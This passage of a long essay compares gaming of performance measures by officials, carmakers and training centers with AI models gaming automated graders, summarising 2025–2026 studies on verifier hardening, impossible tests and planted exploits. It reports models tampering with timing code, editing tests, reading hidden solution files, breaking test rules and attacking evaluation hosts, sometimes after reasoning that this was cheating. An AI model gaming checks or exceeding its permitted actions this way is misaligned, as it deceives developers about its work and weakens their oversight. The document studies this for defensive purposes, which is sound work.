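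Only some cities had been cheating. Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could examine separately, 33 had a statistically clear jump, and in 12 the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms. Underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

These jumps also show that more than four years of embassy readings had not ended the underreporting. The readings were only a partial test of publicity, because the Americans reported finer particles than PM10 and measured only five cities, so most residents still had no independent figure for their own city.

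Online searches for anti-haze masks tripled as soon as air pollution monitoring was automated, and searches for air filters rose by about a fifth, although the government was also publicizing air pollution more at the time. Satellite data show that the air grew cleaner between 2011 and 2016, but Greenstone and colleagues don't estimate how much of the improvement came from better monitoring.

Officials who could no longer edit the readings could still interfere with the sensors, because city environmental bureaus still ran the stations. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, report that a common trick was to spray water near the sensors, which lowers the particle count. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes removed it when the readings fell implausibly low. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting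 in China*, compared official readings with American ones from 2015 to 2017 and found signs that some local governments were still misreporting, particularly on high-pollution days.

In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms itself and gave each one cities in several provinces to keep them from getting too close to local officials. But the firms also sold monitoring equipment and services to city governments. Fisman and colleagues looked at cities and firms that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018. Before the reform, a city had about a one-in-eight chance of signing a contract with a given firm in a given quarter. Afterwards, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm that ran the city's stations than for the other five. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young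 enough to be promoted.

After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite estimates didn't change. Local officials also took less action over air pollution against factories within 15 kilometers of a station, compared with those 30 to 45 kilometers away. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion in these cities undid 65% to 130% of the improvement from outsourcing.

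Cities chose when to sign these contracts, so something else might have changed at the same time. Satellite estimates are also much less precise than ground stations and could miss a small improvement in air quality. Still, falling readings, unchanged satellite data and fewer penalties near the stations are hard to explain together unless somebody was manipulating the readings.

### Fuel ratings of European cars

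European carmakers had tested their cars' fuel use in laboratories for years before much depended on the results. In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars. It calculates those emissions from the cars' rated fuel use. National governments began to base car taxes on the same ratings. If carmakers had changed nothing, they would have faced fines averaging €1,250 per car.

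*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compared cars' fuel-use ratings with fuel purchases by more than 250,000 Dutch drivers. The gap between real and rated fuel use was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007. It then grew, and 2014 models used over 50% more fuel on the road than in the test. About 65% of the improvement in the ratings did not occur on the road, so a rating that fell by 2 liters per 100 kilometers meant a real saving of about 0.7 liters.

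Most of these drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could make the gap larger in every year, but it wouldn't explain why the gap grew. Fuel logs that German drivers kept show a similar rise in the gap, from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to 37% for those registered in 2016 (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*).

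Carmakers could game the old test by taping over a test car's seams, taking off its side mirrors and over-inflating its tires, or by tuning the engine for the exact sequence of speeds in the test. The rules didn't expressly forbid modifying test cars, and the outside laboratories that ran the tests depended on the carmakers for funding.

Car buyers can come out ahead when carmakers game the ratings, even if the ratings mislead them. Suppose a carmaker can meet the emissions limit honestly only by adding €800 to the price of a large car, so that more people choose a small one. A buyer who values the large car at €500 more than the small one, after fuel costs, then buys the small one and loses that €500. If the carmaker games the test instead, it can drop the surcharge, and the buyer gets the large car. But if the false rating understates the large car's fuel costs by €300, a buyer who would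 be €200 better off with the small car will choose the large one by mistake.

In this example, one buyer gains €500 and the other loses €200. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European market, the gains from lower prices were about ten times the losses from mistaken choices. Without an emissions limit, gaming would hurt buyers with no offsetting benefit, since makers could charge more for cars that seemed economical. The buyers' gains do not make gaming good for society, because Reynaert and Sallee put the climate damage from the false savings at $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014. They also find that the limit roughly triples what a carmaker gains by gaming while its rivals stay honest.

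The gap was public knowledge long before the EU changed the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research organisation where Díaz and colleagues work, began publishing a series of reports on it in 2012, but the gap kept growing until 2016. A more realistic test, the WLTP, replaced the old one in stages from 2017. In the German fuel logs, the gap fell to about 8% for cars registered in 2018, then rose to 11% or 12% for cars registered from 2021 to 2023. On-board fuel meters, required in new cars since 2021, show a larger gap, but it grew only from 18% to 19% over those three years.

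The new test removed most of the old error for ordinary cars, but it is far less accurate for plug-in hybrids, which run on either a battery or fuel. The official rating assumes that people drive on the battery much more than they do. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their rated amount of carbon dioxide on average. Carmakers can benefit from this without tampering with anything, because each plug-in hybrid they sell lowers their official average emissions by more than their real average. The EU is due to adjust the assumption in 2027.

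The switch to a new test also gave carmakers a temporary reason to do badly on it. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, warned in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that carmakers could inflate their first results under the new test to weaken their later targets. It estimated that an extra 10 grams per kilometer would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025. This was a warning about an incentive rather than a measurement of what carmakers did.

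Real emissions have fallen much less than the official figures. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average for new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Almost all of that 15% came from the growing number of electric cars. Among cars with a combustion engine, the official average fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%.

### Job placements in American training centers

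The US Department of Labor revised its measures of job training several times over two decades, usually after learning how training centers had responded to the previous version (Courty and Marschke, 2003, *Making Government Accountable*). The program was meant to raise poor people's long-term earnings, but the department used a quicker measure, the share of trainees who had a job on the day their center closed their case. Under a 1982 law, centers that did well on measures like this received extra funding.

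In an earlier version of the program, centers could close a case whenever they liked. The department noticed that some centers kept cases open for two or three years after last seeing the trainee, presumably to avoid recording a failure. It responded by requiring centers to close a case once a trainee had gone 90 days without training.

Centers then typically closed a case at once if the trainee had a job when training ended. Otherwise, they closed it on the day the trainee found work or when the 90 days ran out. If centers had been required to report on the last day of training, their reported employment rates would have been about 20% lower, for example 51% instead of 64%.

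The training centers' behavior at the end of the financial year is harder to explain as good casework. Centers well above or far below their target tended to close the cases of unemployed trainees before the year ended, when the failures couldn't affect their award, while centers just above their target tended to hold those cases over to the next year. The centers that did this most also raised their trainees' earnings the least. Courty and Marschke conclude that timing the closures took resources away from training, although badly run centers might be both worse at training and more prone to gaming.

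Investigations by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, suggested that the measures also pushed centers towards quick job placements with no lasting benefit. In 1990 the department began to measure employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. It also dropped a measure of cost per placement that had discouraged longer training. Courty and Marschke later surveyed the centers, and nine of the eleven that answered said they kept in touch with trainees or employers until the thirteenth week. Some paid for childcare, transport or clothes, or urged employers to be patient with a struggling trainee, but the help stopped after the thirteenth week.

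This was probably an improvement, since three months in a job is worth more to a trainee than one day. But some centers merely moved their attention to a later date. In 2000 a new law extended the follow-up to six months, compared trainees' earnings before and after the program, and added surveys of trainees and employers. The earnings comparison was meant to deal with another problem, that centers could score well by enrolling people who would have found jobs anyway. Courty and Marschke wrote too soon afterwards to say whether it worked. They suggest measuring employment on a random date within a long window, so that centers have no particular day to prepare for.

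They see the sequence as a designer learning from experience, and the later measures look harder to game. It is much less clear whether trainees' earnings improved as a result. The one large experiment on the program covered only 16 of about 620 centers, took seven years and cost about $21 million, so the department couldn't repeat it after every revision. Political pressure may also explain some of the changes. For instance, companies that sold classroom training had lobbied against the cost measure.

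A designer can't avoid this process by choosing a measure with a good record. In Marschke and Courty's *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems*, the designer finds out how agents will game a measure only after putting it into use.

### Publicity or control of the measurement?

Publicity seems to have worked mainly by pushing the designers to act. New York's officials already knew about the bunching, but they didn't ban re-scoring until newspapers wrote about it. They then did so within about three months. In China and Europe, years of outside readings helped bring about new monitoring systems while the gaming continued. The people doing the gaming had little reason to stop, because an inflated exam score still counted as a pass and a false fuel rating still counted towards the emissions limit.

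In New York, taking the marking away from the teachers removed that reward, because they had been gaming the marking itself. The training centers' later exploits did not depend on the centers doing their own recording. A center would have gained by keeping trainees in work until the thirteenth week even if somebody else had checked on them then. Carmakers also benefit from the rating of plug-in hybrids regardless of who does the measuring, because the error is in the test's assumptions and an honest laboratory would reproduce it.

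It also matters who pays the new measurer. The European laboratories were formally independent but depended on carmakers' fees. China's government paid the monitoring firms itself, but the cities got around this by giving the firms other contracts. New York's teachers had no obvious way to reward a stranger at another school for a generous mark, and the stranger had little reason to care whether a particular student passed.

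These comparisons cover only gaming that someone detected. The researchers could check against satellite data, fuel purchases, an experiment or a suspicious cluster of scores. Without such evidence, gaming may go on for years unrecorded. The known cases therefore probably make correction look easier than it is, because a designer with a second source of data can also see whether a correction is working. They could also make publicity look less effective than it is, because if agents stop gaming as soon as a newspaper contacts them, there is less of a scandal to investigate and little for researchers to measure.

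Even in these cases, the evidence that gaming stopped is limited by the method used to detect it. The absence of bunching in 2013 shows that New York's markers were no longer raising scores that fell just short of a pass, but not whether teachers had begun to drill students on likely questions or to be more generous with the course grades they still controlled. A future official who sees no bunching may also forget why the state pays for central marking, which is how designers in the loophole cycle come to drop a safeguard that works.

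## Does correcting automatic graders stop AI models from gaming them?

When developers train or test an AI model on a practical task, such as fixing a computer program, they usually use another program, called a *verifier*, to check whether the model succeeded and score the result. Researchers can attack and repair a verifier a dozen times in a day, which nobody could do with an exam or a fuel test, and they can count the exploits that still work after each repair.

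In experiments published in 2026, repeated correction greatly reduced gaming by models that couldn't see the verifier's code. Models that could read the repaired code still gamed the verifier in many cases, and some repairs made it reject honest work.

### How many tasks can models game?

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks that a model performs at a computer's command line, such as installing software or repairing a program. They told three leading models to pass each task without doing it, and hid the grader's code from them. Another model then classified the passing attempts as gaming or honest work, identifying gaming on 323 tasks (16%). The researchers checked 49 of these by hand and found no classification mistakes.

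Many tasks had several exploits. One task required working display software, and the models found three ways to pass, each by faking a different sign that the software was there. Correcting the grader to detect one fake would have left the other two usable.

The 16% figure is less certain than it looks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same number of gaming attempts, 3,632, but across 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. The two papers agree on one collection, SETA, and differ on the rest, possibly because their methods for removing duplicate tasks differ. For Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used collection, the second paper counts 47 of 89 tasks, compared with 13 in the first. Both papers' counts also miss any exploit that the three models failed to find.

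A stronger model finds more wrong answers that a grader will accept. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software. Rajan had a model write wrong fixes designed to pass each task's tests, ran them, and compared their behavior with that of the correct fix. On the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4 got a wrong fix accepted for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%.

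These rates depend on what counts as wrong. Rajan counted any fix that behaved differently from the correct one on some input, though a few of those may be acceptable. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attackers also saw the beginning of the correct fix, which a model in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate on the broader measure was 32.0%.

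The first version of the audit, in June 2026, incorrectly put Sonnet 4's rate at 28.6% because it included three tasks on which the only "exploits" that passed were actually the correct fix.

All these figures measure what verifiers accept when a model is trying to cheat. Wrong work is less common among ordinary submissions. Rajan checked 873 fixes that developers had used to train an open coding model because they passed the tests. The sample excluded any that matched the correct fix, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of it to be wrong. On the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, another coding test, reviewing models confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 that had passed, though they left other suspicious cases undecided.

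### One model attacks and another repairs

Zhong and colleagues automated the correction with a *hacker-fixer loop*. A model playing the hacker gets up to three attempts to pass a task without doing it. If an attempt succeeds, a model playing the fixer rewrites the verifier to block it. A model playing the solver then tries the task honestly. If the solver passes, the new verifier replaces the old one; otherwise, the loop discards the repair and the fixer tries again. The hacker then attacks the new verifier, and the loop repeats until the hacker finds no more exploits or the loop reaches ten rounds.

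The researchers let the hacker read the verifier's code so that a weak model could find errors that a stronger one might later find without seeing the code. They also gave the fixers a shared store where each could leave repairs for fixers working on other tasks.

A relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, played both the hacker and the fixer. The researchers then tested the repaired verifiers against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which couldn't see the code. They described a known exploit to it in some attacks and gave it no hints in others. The table shows how often its attacks succeeded.

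| Tasks | Type of attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Known exploit | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | No hints | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Known exploit | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | No hints | 39% | 17% |

The loop did much better on KernelBench because its tasks share a verifier. Each task asks for a fast program for a graphics chip, and the verifier times the program and compares its output with a reference. An exploit that tampers with the timing works on every task, and so does the repair. Fixers working on 45 tasks added 171 changes to the shared store. The final verifier for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from that task itself.

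Terminal Bench tasks have little in common, so each needs its own tests, and most repairs help only one task. Most of the eight known exploits there, which came from human researchers, tampered with tools that the verifier relied on. The hacker often didn't find such tricks, so the fixer had no reason to block them. After the repairs, the most successful of the eight still worked in 73% of attempts, down from 87%. At least one of the eight still worked on 92% of the tasks.

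Some grading errors cannot be fixed by changing the tests. In one task, the model must destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Once the file is gone, the verifier cannot detect whether the model overwrote it or just deleted it. Fixing this would require redesigning the system on which the task runs.

Repairing a verifier can also make it easier to exploit. In a variant of the experiment where the hacker couldn't read the verifier's code, the known exploits succeeded against the repaired Terminal Bench verifiers in 51% of attempts, up from 43% before the repairs. Both figures exclude solutions that a judge found to be honest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the fixers had added new code to the verifiers without protecting it from the known exploits.

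An attacker might still be able to game the repaired KernelBench verifier, despite the zeros. The researchers collected one set of attacks and regraded it with each new version of the verifier. They argue that an attacker who can't see the verifier and gets no feedback would have submitted the same work. That is reasonable for a single test, but a model in training gets a reward after each attempt and can learn from it. The loop's own hacker was also still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped the loop after 14 rounds.

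### Moving the verifier out of reach

Many of the Terminal Bench exploits were possible because the verifier ran in the same workspace the model had just used. A model could leave behind a tampered tool that the verifier would then use. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues removed this opportunity before starting the loop by running the verifier in a fresh workspace and copying in only a listed set of files that it needed to mark. The fixer could shorten that list as well as rewrite the tests.

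They then ran up to 15 rounds with a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, as both hacker and fixer. The table shows how often a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| What Claude Opus 5 was doing | Original verifier | After the move | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking with known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacking without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
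| Attacking after reading the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Working honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Moving the verifier accounted for most of the protection against known exploits. New York similarly stopped teachers from inflating marks by sending exams to other schools to be marked. After the verifier was moved, Opus 5 did worse with descriptions of known exploits than with no hints, probably because the descriptions pointed it to openings that no longer existed. Publishing an old exploit seems to do little harm once the designer has blocked the whole class of exploits it belongs to.

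Knowing how the current verifier works is much more useful. When Opus 5 could read the repaired code, it still succeeded in 63% of attempts, and it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 72% of the tasks. The protection therefore depends heavily on keeping the code secret, but the code could leak, or models could work it out from their rewards.

More rounds helped, but by less each time. The first two rounds cut Opus 5's success with the code from 96% to 77%, while the last five cut it only from 67% to 63%.

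On KernelBench, Opus 5 also never succeeded after the repairs when given known exploits or no hints, but it succeeded in 81% of attempts when it could read the code. On one KernelBench task, the fixer made five successive repairs. The early attacks tampered with stored answers, and the later ones exploited differences between how the verifier checked a program's results and how it timed the program. The hacker then failed three times in a row, so the loop labeled the verifier robust, but Opus 5 later found another way to distort the timing.

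To test whether repetition mattered, Zeng and colleagues also collected up to 15 successful attacks on each Terminal Bench verifier and had the fixer address them all in a single repair. Opus 5 then succeeded in 83% of attempts when it could read the code, compared with 63% after the full loop. This difference would be expected if repairs push the hacker towards exploits it didn't need earlier. But the loop also cost about six times as much per task, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computing rather than from alternating attacks and repairs.

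The 102 tasks were ones that Luna could both solve and game, so these percentages don't describe Terminal Bench as a whole.

### When repairs reject honest work

The first KernelBench loop ended with a verifier that was impossible to game because it rejected every attempt, including honest ones. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a single reference solution for each task. None of these solutions used the standard method for loading custom graphics code, although the task instructions demonstrate it. The reference solutions therefore still passed when the fixers banned that method along with the exploits.

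In round 11, a fixer had tested the standard method, found that the verifier rejected it, and relaxed the ban. The share of Gemini's honest attempts that passed rose from zero to 94%. Within two rounds, the fixer had copied the ban back from the shared store, where fixers on other tasks had left it, and the share was zero again. The correction was lost because the fixers who restored the ban hadn't seen the harm it did, which is much the same reason corrections are lost in Jehiel and Newman's model.

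After the loop ended, the researchers showed a fixer one honest solution that the verifier had rejected and asked it to make the smallest change to the verifier that would let the solution pass. With that change, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts passed, and the attacks still failed. The KernelBench figures in the first table include this change.

The same change would have made gaming easier earlier in the loop. When the researchers applied it to the verifier from round 5, the success rate of known exploits rose from 5% to 41%. At that stage, the checks that rejected honest work were also blocking most of the gaming. A low rate of gaming is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rate for honest work.

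On Terminal Bench, a model did play the solver, and the pass rate for honest attempts fell less, from 76% to 65%. A repair had to let one honest solution through, but it could still block others. In a task about debugging a statistical program, the fixer added a check that compared some of the program's calculations with a reference. The check caught models that faked the result but also rejected honest attempts that had changed the calculation for a good reason.

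The repairs still made honest attempts more likely to pass relative to attacks. An honest attempt was about twice as likely to pass as an attack without hints before the repairs, and about four times as likely afterwards. The advantage over attacks using known exploits rose only slightly, from 1.5 times to about 1.7.

Zeng and colleagues checked each repair more thoroughly. A model reviewed the change, the loop re-marked a collection of honest solutions, and a solver that hadn't seen the task before attempted it. Opus 5's honest pass rate fell by only 2 points. When the researchers left out all three checks, the repairs rejected another 20% of honest attempts, lowering the pass rate to 71%, while Opus 5's success at gaming with the code was 58% instead of 63%.

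A repair can also appear successful when it has failed. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the wrong fixes in SWE-bench Verified, and 62% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. In a run where the new tests weren't screened, a model acting as judge classified seven of eight tasks as repaired. Rajan then ran the tests against the wrong fixes and could confirm only one repair. The judge was a second proxy, of the kind Christiano feared designers would come to rely on.

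Rajan now counts a repair only if running the new test shows that it accepts the correct fix and rejects the wrong one. By that standard, Rajan repaired the tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data. Each repaired test is certain to reject the wrong fix it was written for, but it might still accept a different wrong fix.

Human engineers also miss errors when they correct graders. SWE-bench Pro's makers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and had an attacker try to pass each one with a wrong fix, once without seeing the tests and once with them visible. Wrong fixes passed on 23 tasks. Rajan didn't run the same attacks on the old version, so the result doesn't show how much the engineers had improved it.

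### Turning every exploit into a new rule

In the loops above, only the verifier changed. In the simulated regulations of Liu and colleagues, the model also kept learning as the rules grew stricter. Their test, SocioHack, contains 72 rule systems. Thirty-two imitate real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes, 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and 20 move those planted loopholes to invented worlds.

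The model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes plans to earn as many points as it can. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second language model simulates each plan by working out which actions it involves, what happens, and how many points that earns. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it. In training, a plan that breaks any of the added rules earns no reward, and a plan that beats the previous best score earns extra.

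After ten rounds of six plans each, the trained model had found 61% of the loopholes that real authorities had closed. An untrained model that wrote 60 plans found 54%, so most of these loopholes could be found without training. In the invented worlds, the untrained model found 61% and the trained model found 52%.

Even the 61% may be too high. In a simulation of airline ticket rules, the language model judging the results credited a single plan with nine of the ten loopholes that airlines had closed. The plan included a well-known trick, buying a cheaper ticket to a farther city and getting off at the connection, but the judge also gave credit for ordinary advice, such as comparing fuel surcharges.

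Larger penalties made little difference. In a simulated social network, for example, a plan loses 10 points if the platform removes a post and 100 if it suspends the account. The researchers varied such penalties in the 32 historical systems from zero to 20 times their normal size. With higher penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but it still found most of them. This is probably because the penalties apply only to detected violations, and a plan can exploit a loophole without breaking the letter of the rules.

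In five of the simulations, the model kept finding loopholes over 100 rounds. It found 219 in total, from 12 in the National Basketball Association's salary rules to 65 in the airline ticket rules.

The simulation of American drug patents shows the difference between correcting an exploit's wording and correcting its mechanism. One loophole let manufacturers obtain several 30-month delays before a cheaper competitor could enter the market. The system added a rule allowing only one delay, as Congress did in 2003. It later restricted payments to competitors for staying out of the market. The Supreme Court opened such payments to legal challenge in 2013. Further rules limited repeated lawsuits and small changes to a drug, which Congress has considered doing but has not done.

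All these methods are profitable because they delay competitors, and a rule against one of them doesn't make delay itself less profitable. Liu and colleagues call for corrections that target the mechanism, which here might mean reducing what a manufacturer gains from delay by any method. That can be difficult, since patents are supposed to delay competitors for a time to reward invention.

The corrections were more effective than the number of loopholes suggests. They did not end the search for loopholes, but they made it much less rewarding. In three of the five long runs, the model reached its highest score by about the twelfth round, and the later loopholes earned less. By the last round, the rules rejected all the plans in four of the five simulations.

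The simulation may also give the model too little reason to be honest. Human reviewers checked a sample of 64 plans. In 18 of them, the simulator had recorded no actions because the plan described legitimate conduct that wasn't on the simulator's list. If such plans earn few or no points, the model gains little by returning to honest work when a loophole closes. In a real market, a company could still make money by selling a better product.

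The model might also be gaming the simulator instead of the rules. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing the model pairs of plans and asking which would score higher. It was right 54% of the time, little better than guessing, so they concluded that it probably wasn't exploiting the simulator's biases. I find this test weak because training can strengthen a habit that works without teaching the model to explain or predict why. The human reviews are better evidence. Reviewers accepted about 90% of the simulator's readings of the plans and, in a separate sample, agreed with the judge on 93 of 100 decisions about whether a plan matched a real loophole. Neither check can show that the simulated consequences would follow in the real world.

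### A correction that held

In one case, a single extra check apparently stopped the gaming. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI assistants that use simulated phone apps for tasks such as email and scheduling. The test's verifier compares the assistant's actions with a list of required actions. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the assistant answered, and uses a language model to judge free text.

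When the researchers trained a model with this verifier, it learned to fool the judge. On tasks that required only a written answer, the model sent long strings of meaningless code, and the judge accepted them as correct. The code grew more complex as training went on. The researchers then added a check on the style of the text to every task. The exploit disappeared in later training runs, and they report that the check prevented further reward hacking.

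This correction had two advantages over most of those in SocioHack. It covered all texts of a certain kind, however the model varied the code. The rest of the verifier also allowed few other exploits, because it required particular actions and compared many details exactly.

Froger and colleagues give no figures for the later training runs and don't say how they looked for new exploits. They compared the verifier with human judgments on 450 attempts and found 98% agreement, but those attempts came from models that hadn't trained against the verifier. A model that learned to write wrong answers in normal prose would pass the style check, and the judge would again be the only safeguard.

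## Do AI models stop gaming when told or trained not to?

A developer can also leave the error in the test and instead tell or train the model not to exploit errors. If this worked, it would lower λ, which in Wang and Huang's model is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. Instructions reduce gaming in most models, but they work best when they describe the exploit, and a developer who can describe an exploit can often remove it. Gaming rates also vary between models, from 0.8% of runs to 62.8% in one set of scenarios from December 2026.

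### Models that recognize gaming and do it anyway

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had gamed tasks taken from AI research. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but it changed the function that the scoring code used to read the clock, so the program only appeared fast. When METR asked o3 about such behavior, it responded that users wouldn't want it. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared o3 with four other models from 2024 and 2025 and found that it gamed by far the most, often after instructions not to.

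Newer models still game tests despite rules against it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers tests in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. The rules limit which systems it may attack and how. Every model tested broke these rules some of the time, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that ran the test. In one test, which was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

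In some transcripts, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before taking them, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions to them, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Often, though, models wrote no reasoning about the cheating. When AISI questioned them afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. Confession training is meant to make such answers more reliable.

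An explicit ban doesn't always work either. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* recounts a case from a 2026 METR report in which an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole after a programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. Cases like this don't establish how often such instructions fail.

### Tests that only gaming can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models game tests by altering existing coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written description. For example, if the description implies that a function should return 2, the altered test might require 3. They told models to follow the description over the tests, so an honest model would score zero, and any program that passed had gamed the test.

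The collection has 103 short programming problems and 349 bug fixes in real software, each in two versions. One version changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, gamed 76% of the bug fixes in the first version and 54% in the second, but only 2.9% of the short problems in the first version.

Those results come from the strictest of four instructions. All four told models not to modify the tests. The loosest also asked them to follow the description and pass every test, while the strictest told them to stop if they found a faulty test and explain what was wrong with it. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate varied between 92% and 1% depending on the instruction, and o3's fell from more than 85% to 33%.

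The loosest instruction was impossible to follow in full, and a model that gamed the test was obeying part of it. But both models still gamed more than 85% of the problems when the instruction no longer told them to pass the tests. Stricter wording did not significantly reduce performance on the original tasks, so using it has little downside. It was much less effective on the bug fixes, where the strict instruction lowered GPT-5's gaming rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

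Letting models end the task by flagging it for a human worked better. Without this option, a model that failed the tests got the results back and had to try again. With it, GPT-5's gaming rate on the contradictory bug fixes fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option slightly reduced performance on the original tasks, presumably because models sometimes gave up on work they could have done.

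The ban on modifying tests failed in two ways. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder gamed the contradictory bug fixes, they mostly did so by modifying the tests, which broke the rule. GPT-5 and o3 also used methods that left the tests alone. In one task, GPT-5 followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose by creating a value that counted as equal to any text and therefore matched two different expected answers at once.

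More recent models still game these tests. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), Roth, Bercovich and Efroni report rates of 78% to 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. These figures don't show that models have become worse since 2025, because the wording of the instructions alone can change the rate a lot.

### Does it help to name the exploit?

ImpossibleBench makes honest success impossible, which may push models towards gaming. Planted errors avoid this problem because the designer adds an exploit to a task that a model can do honestly. A program records whether the model uses the exploit, so nobody has to decide from a transcript whether the model cheated.

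In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in 21 text games. Some games had a bug in the rules or a hidden file containing the solution. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Across the four kinds of exploit, average exploitation rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

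A model that resists one exploit may use another. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of its runs. GLM-5.1 read the solution in 10% of its runs and its opponent's instructions in 60%.

In a separate experiment on instructions, forbidding exploits lowered the rate of gaming for all five models but didn't bring it to zero. Raising the stakes had little effect, though Claude and Gemini gamed less when told they would be replaced if they lost. Experience mattered more. In repeated games of Wordle, a model that had read the hidden solution once almost always read it again.

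*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tests instructions on more practical work. Each of its 89 command-line tasks has an added folder called "admin" that contains the reference solution and the tests. The researchers gave five models either no warning or one of four instructions, each more specific than the last. The table shows the share of tasks on which a model opened the planted files.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
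|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended ways of solving the task | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid using a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not access solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read the admin folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

Excluding Gemini, the combined gaming rate falls from 33% with no instruction to 18% with a general warning, 4% with a hint about a leak, and about 1% when the instruction names the files or the folder. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning, which roughly halves the gaming, the most realistic case because a developer usually doesn't know which exploits a test contains. More specific instructions are useful mainly when the developer knows about an error but can't remove it in time.

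The first row probably overstates the amount of gaming. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them, so a model with no other instruction could reasonably have treated them as part of its materials. On one task, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests, which included the full solution, and offered to start again without them. The later rows are clearer evidence of gaming because reading the files broke an instruction.

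Even then, some models found ways to justify themselves. Claude Opus 5, warned about a leak, decided it could consult the reference solution to learn the intended method as long as it didn't take the answer. GLM-5.2 considered whether an instruction not to read the folder's files still allowed it to run them. These are small examples of what Arbital argued about close variants of a banned action, though its argument concerned much more capable systems.

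Gemini gamed more tasks after the general warning (52) than with no warning (41). The difference may be chance, but a warning against using a shortcut also reveals that one exists, so a model may look for it. The other four models gamed less after the warning, so the prohibition evidently affected them more than the hint did.

After the general warning, half of the first openings of the planted files came in the first quarter of a run, so models didn't open them only as a last resort. Models opened the files more often on harder tasks, as they did in the text games. In ImpossibleBench, however, models gamed more when the original task was easy. The results probably differ because a harder task normally makes honest work less likely to succeed, but in ImpossibleBench honest work never succeeds, so a harder task only makes gaming more difficult.

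These rates are minimums, because the program records only the planted exploits. A model that obeyed the ban on the folder and tampered with something else would count as honest.

### When agents see each other cheat

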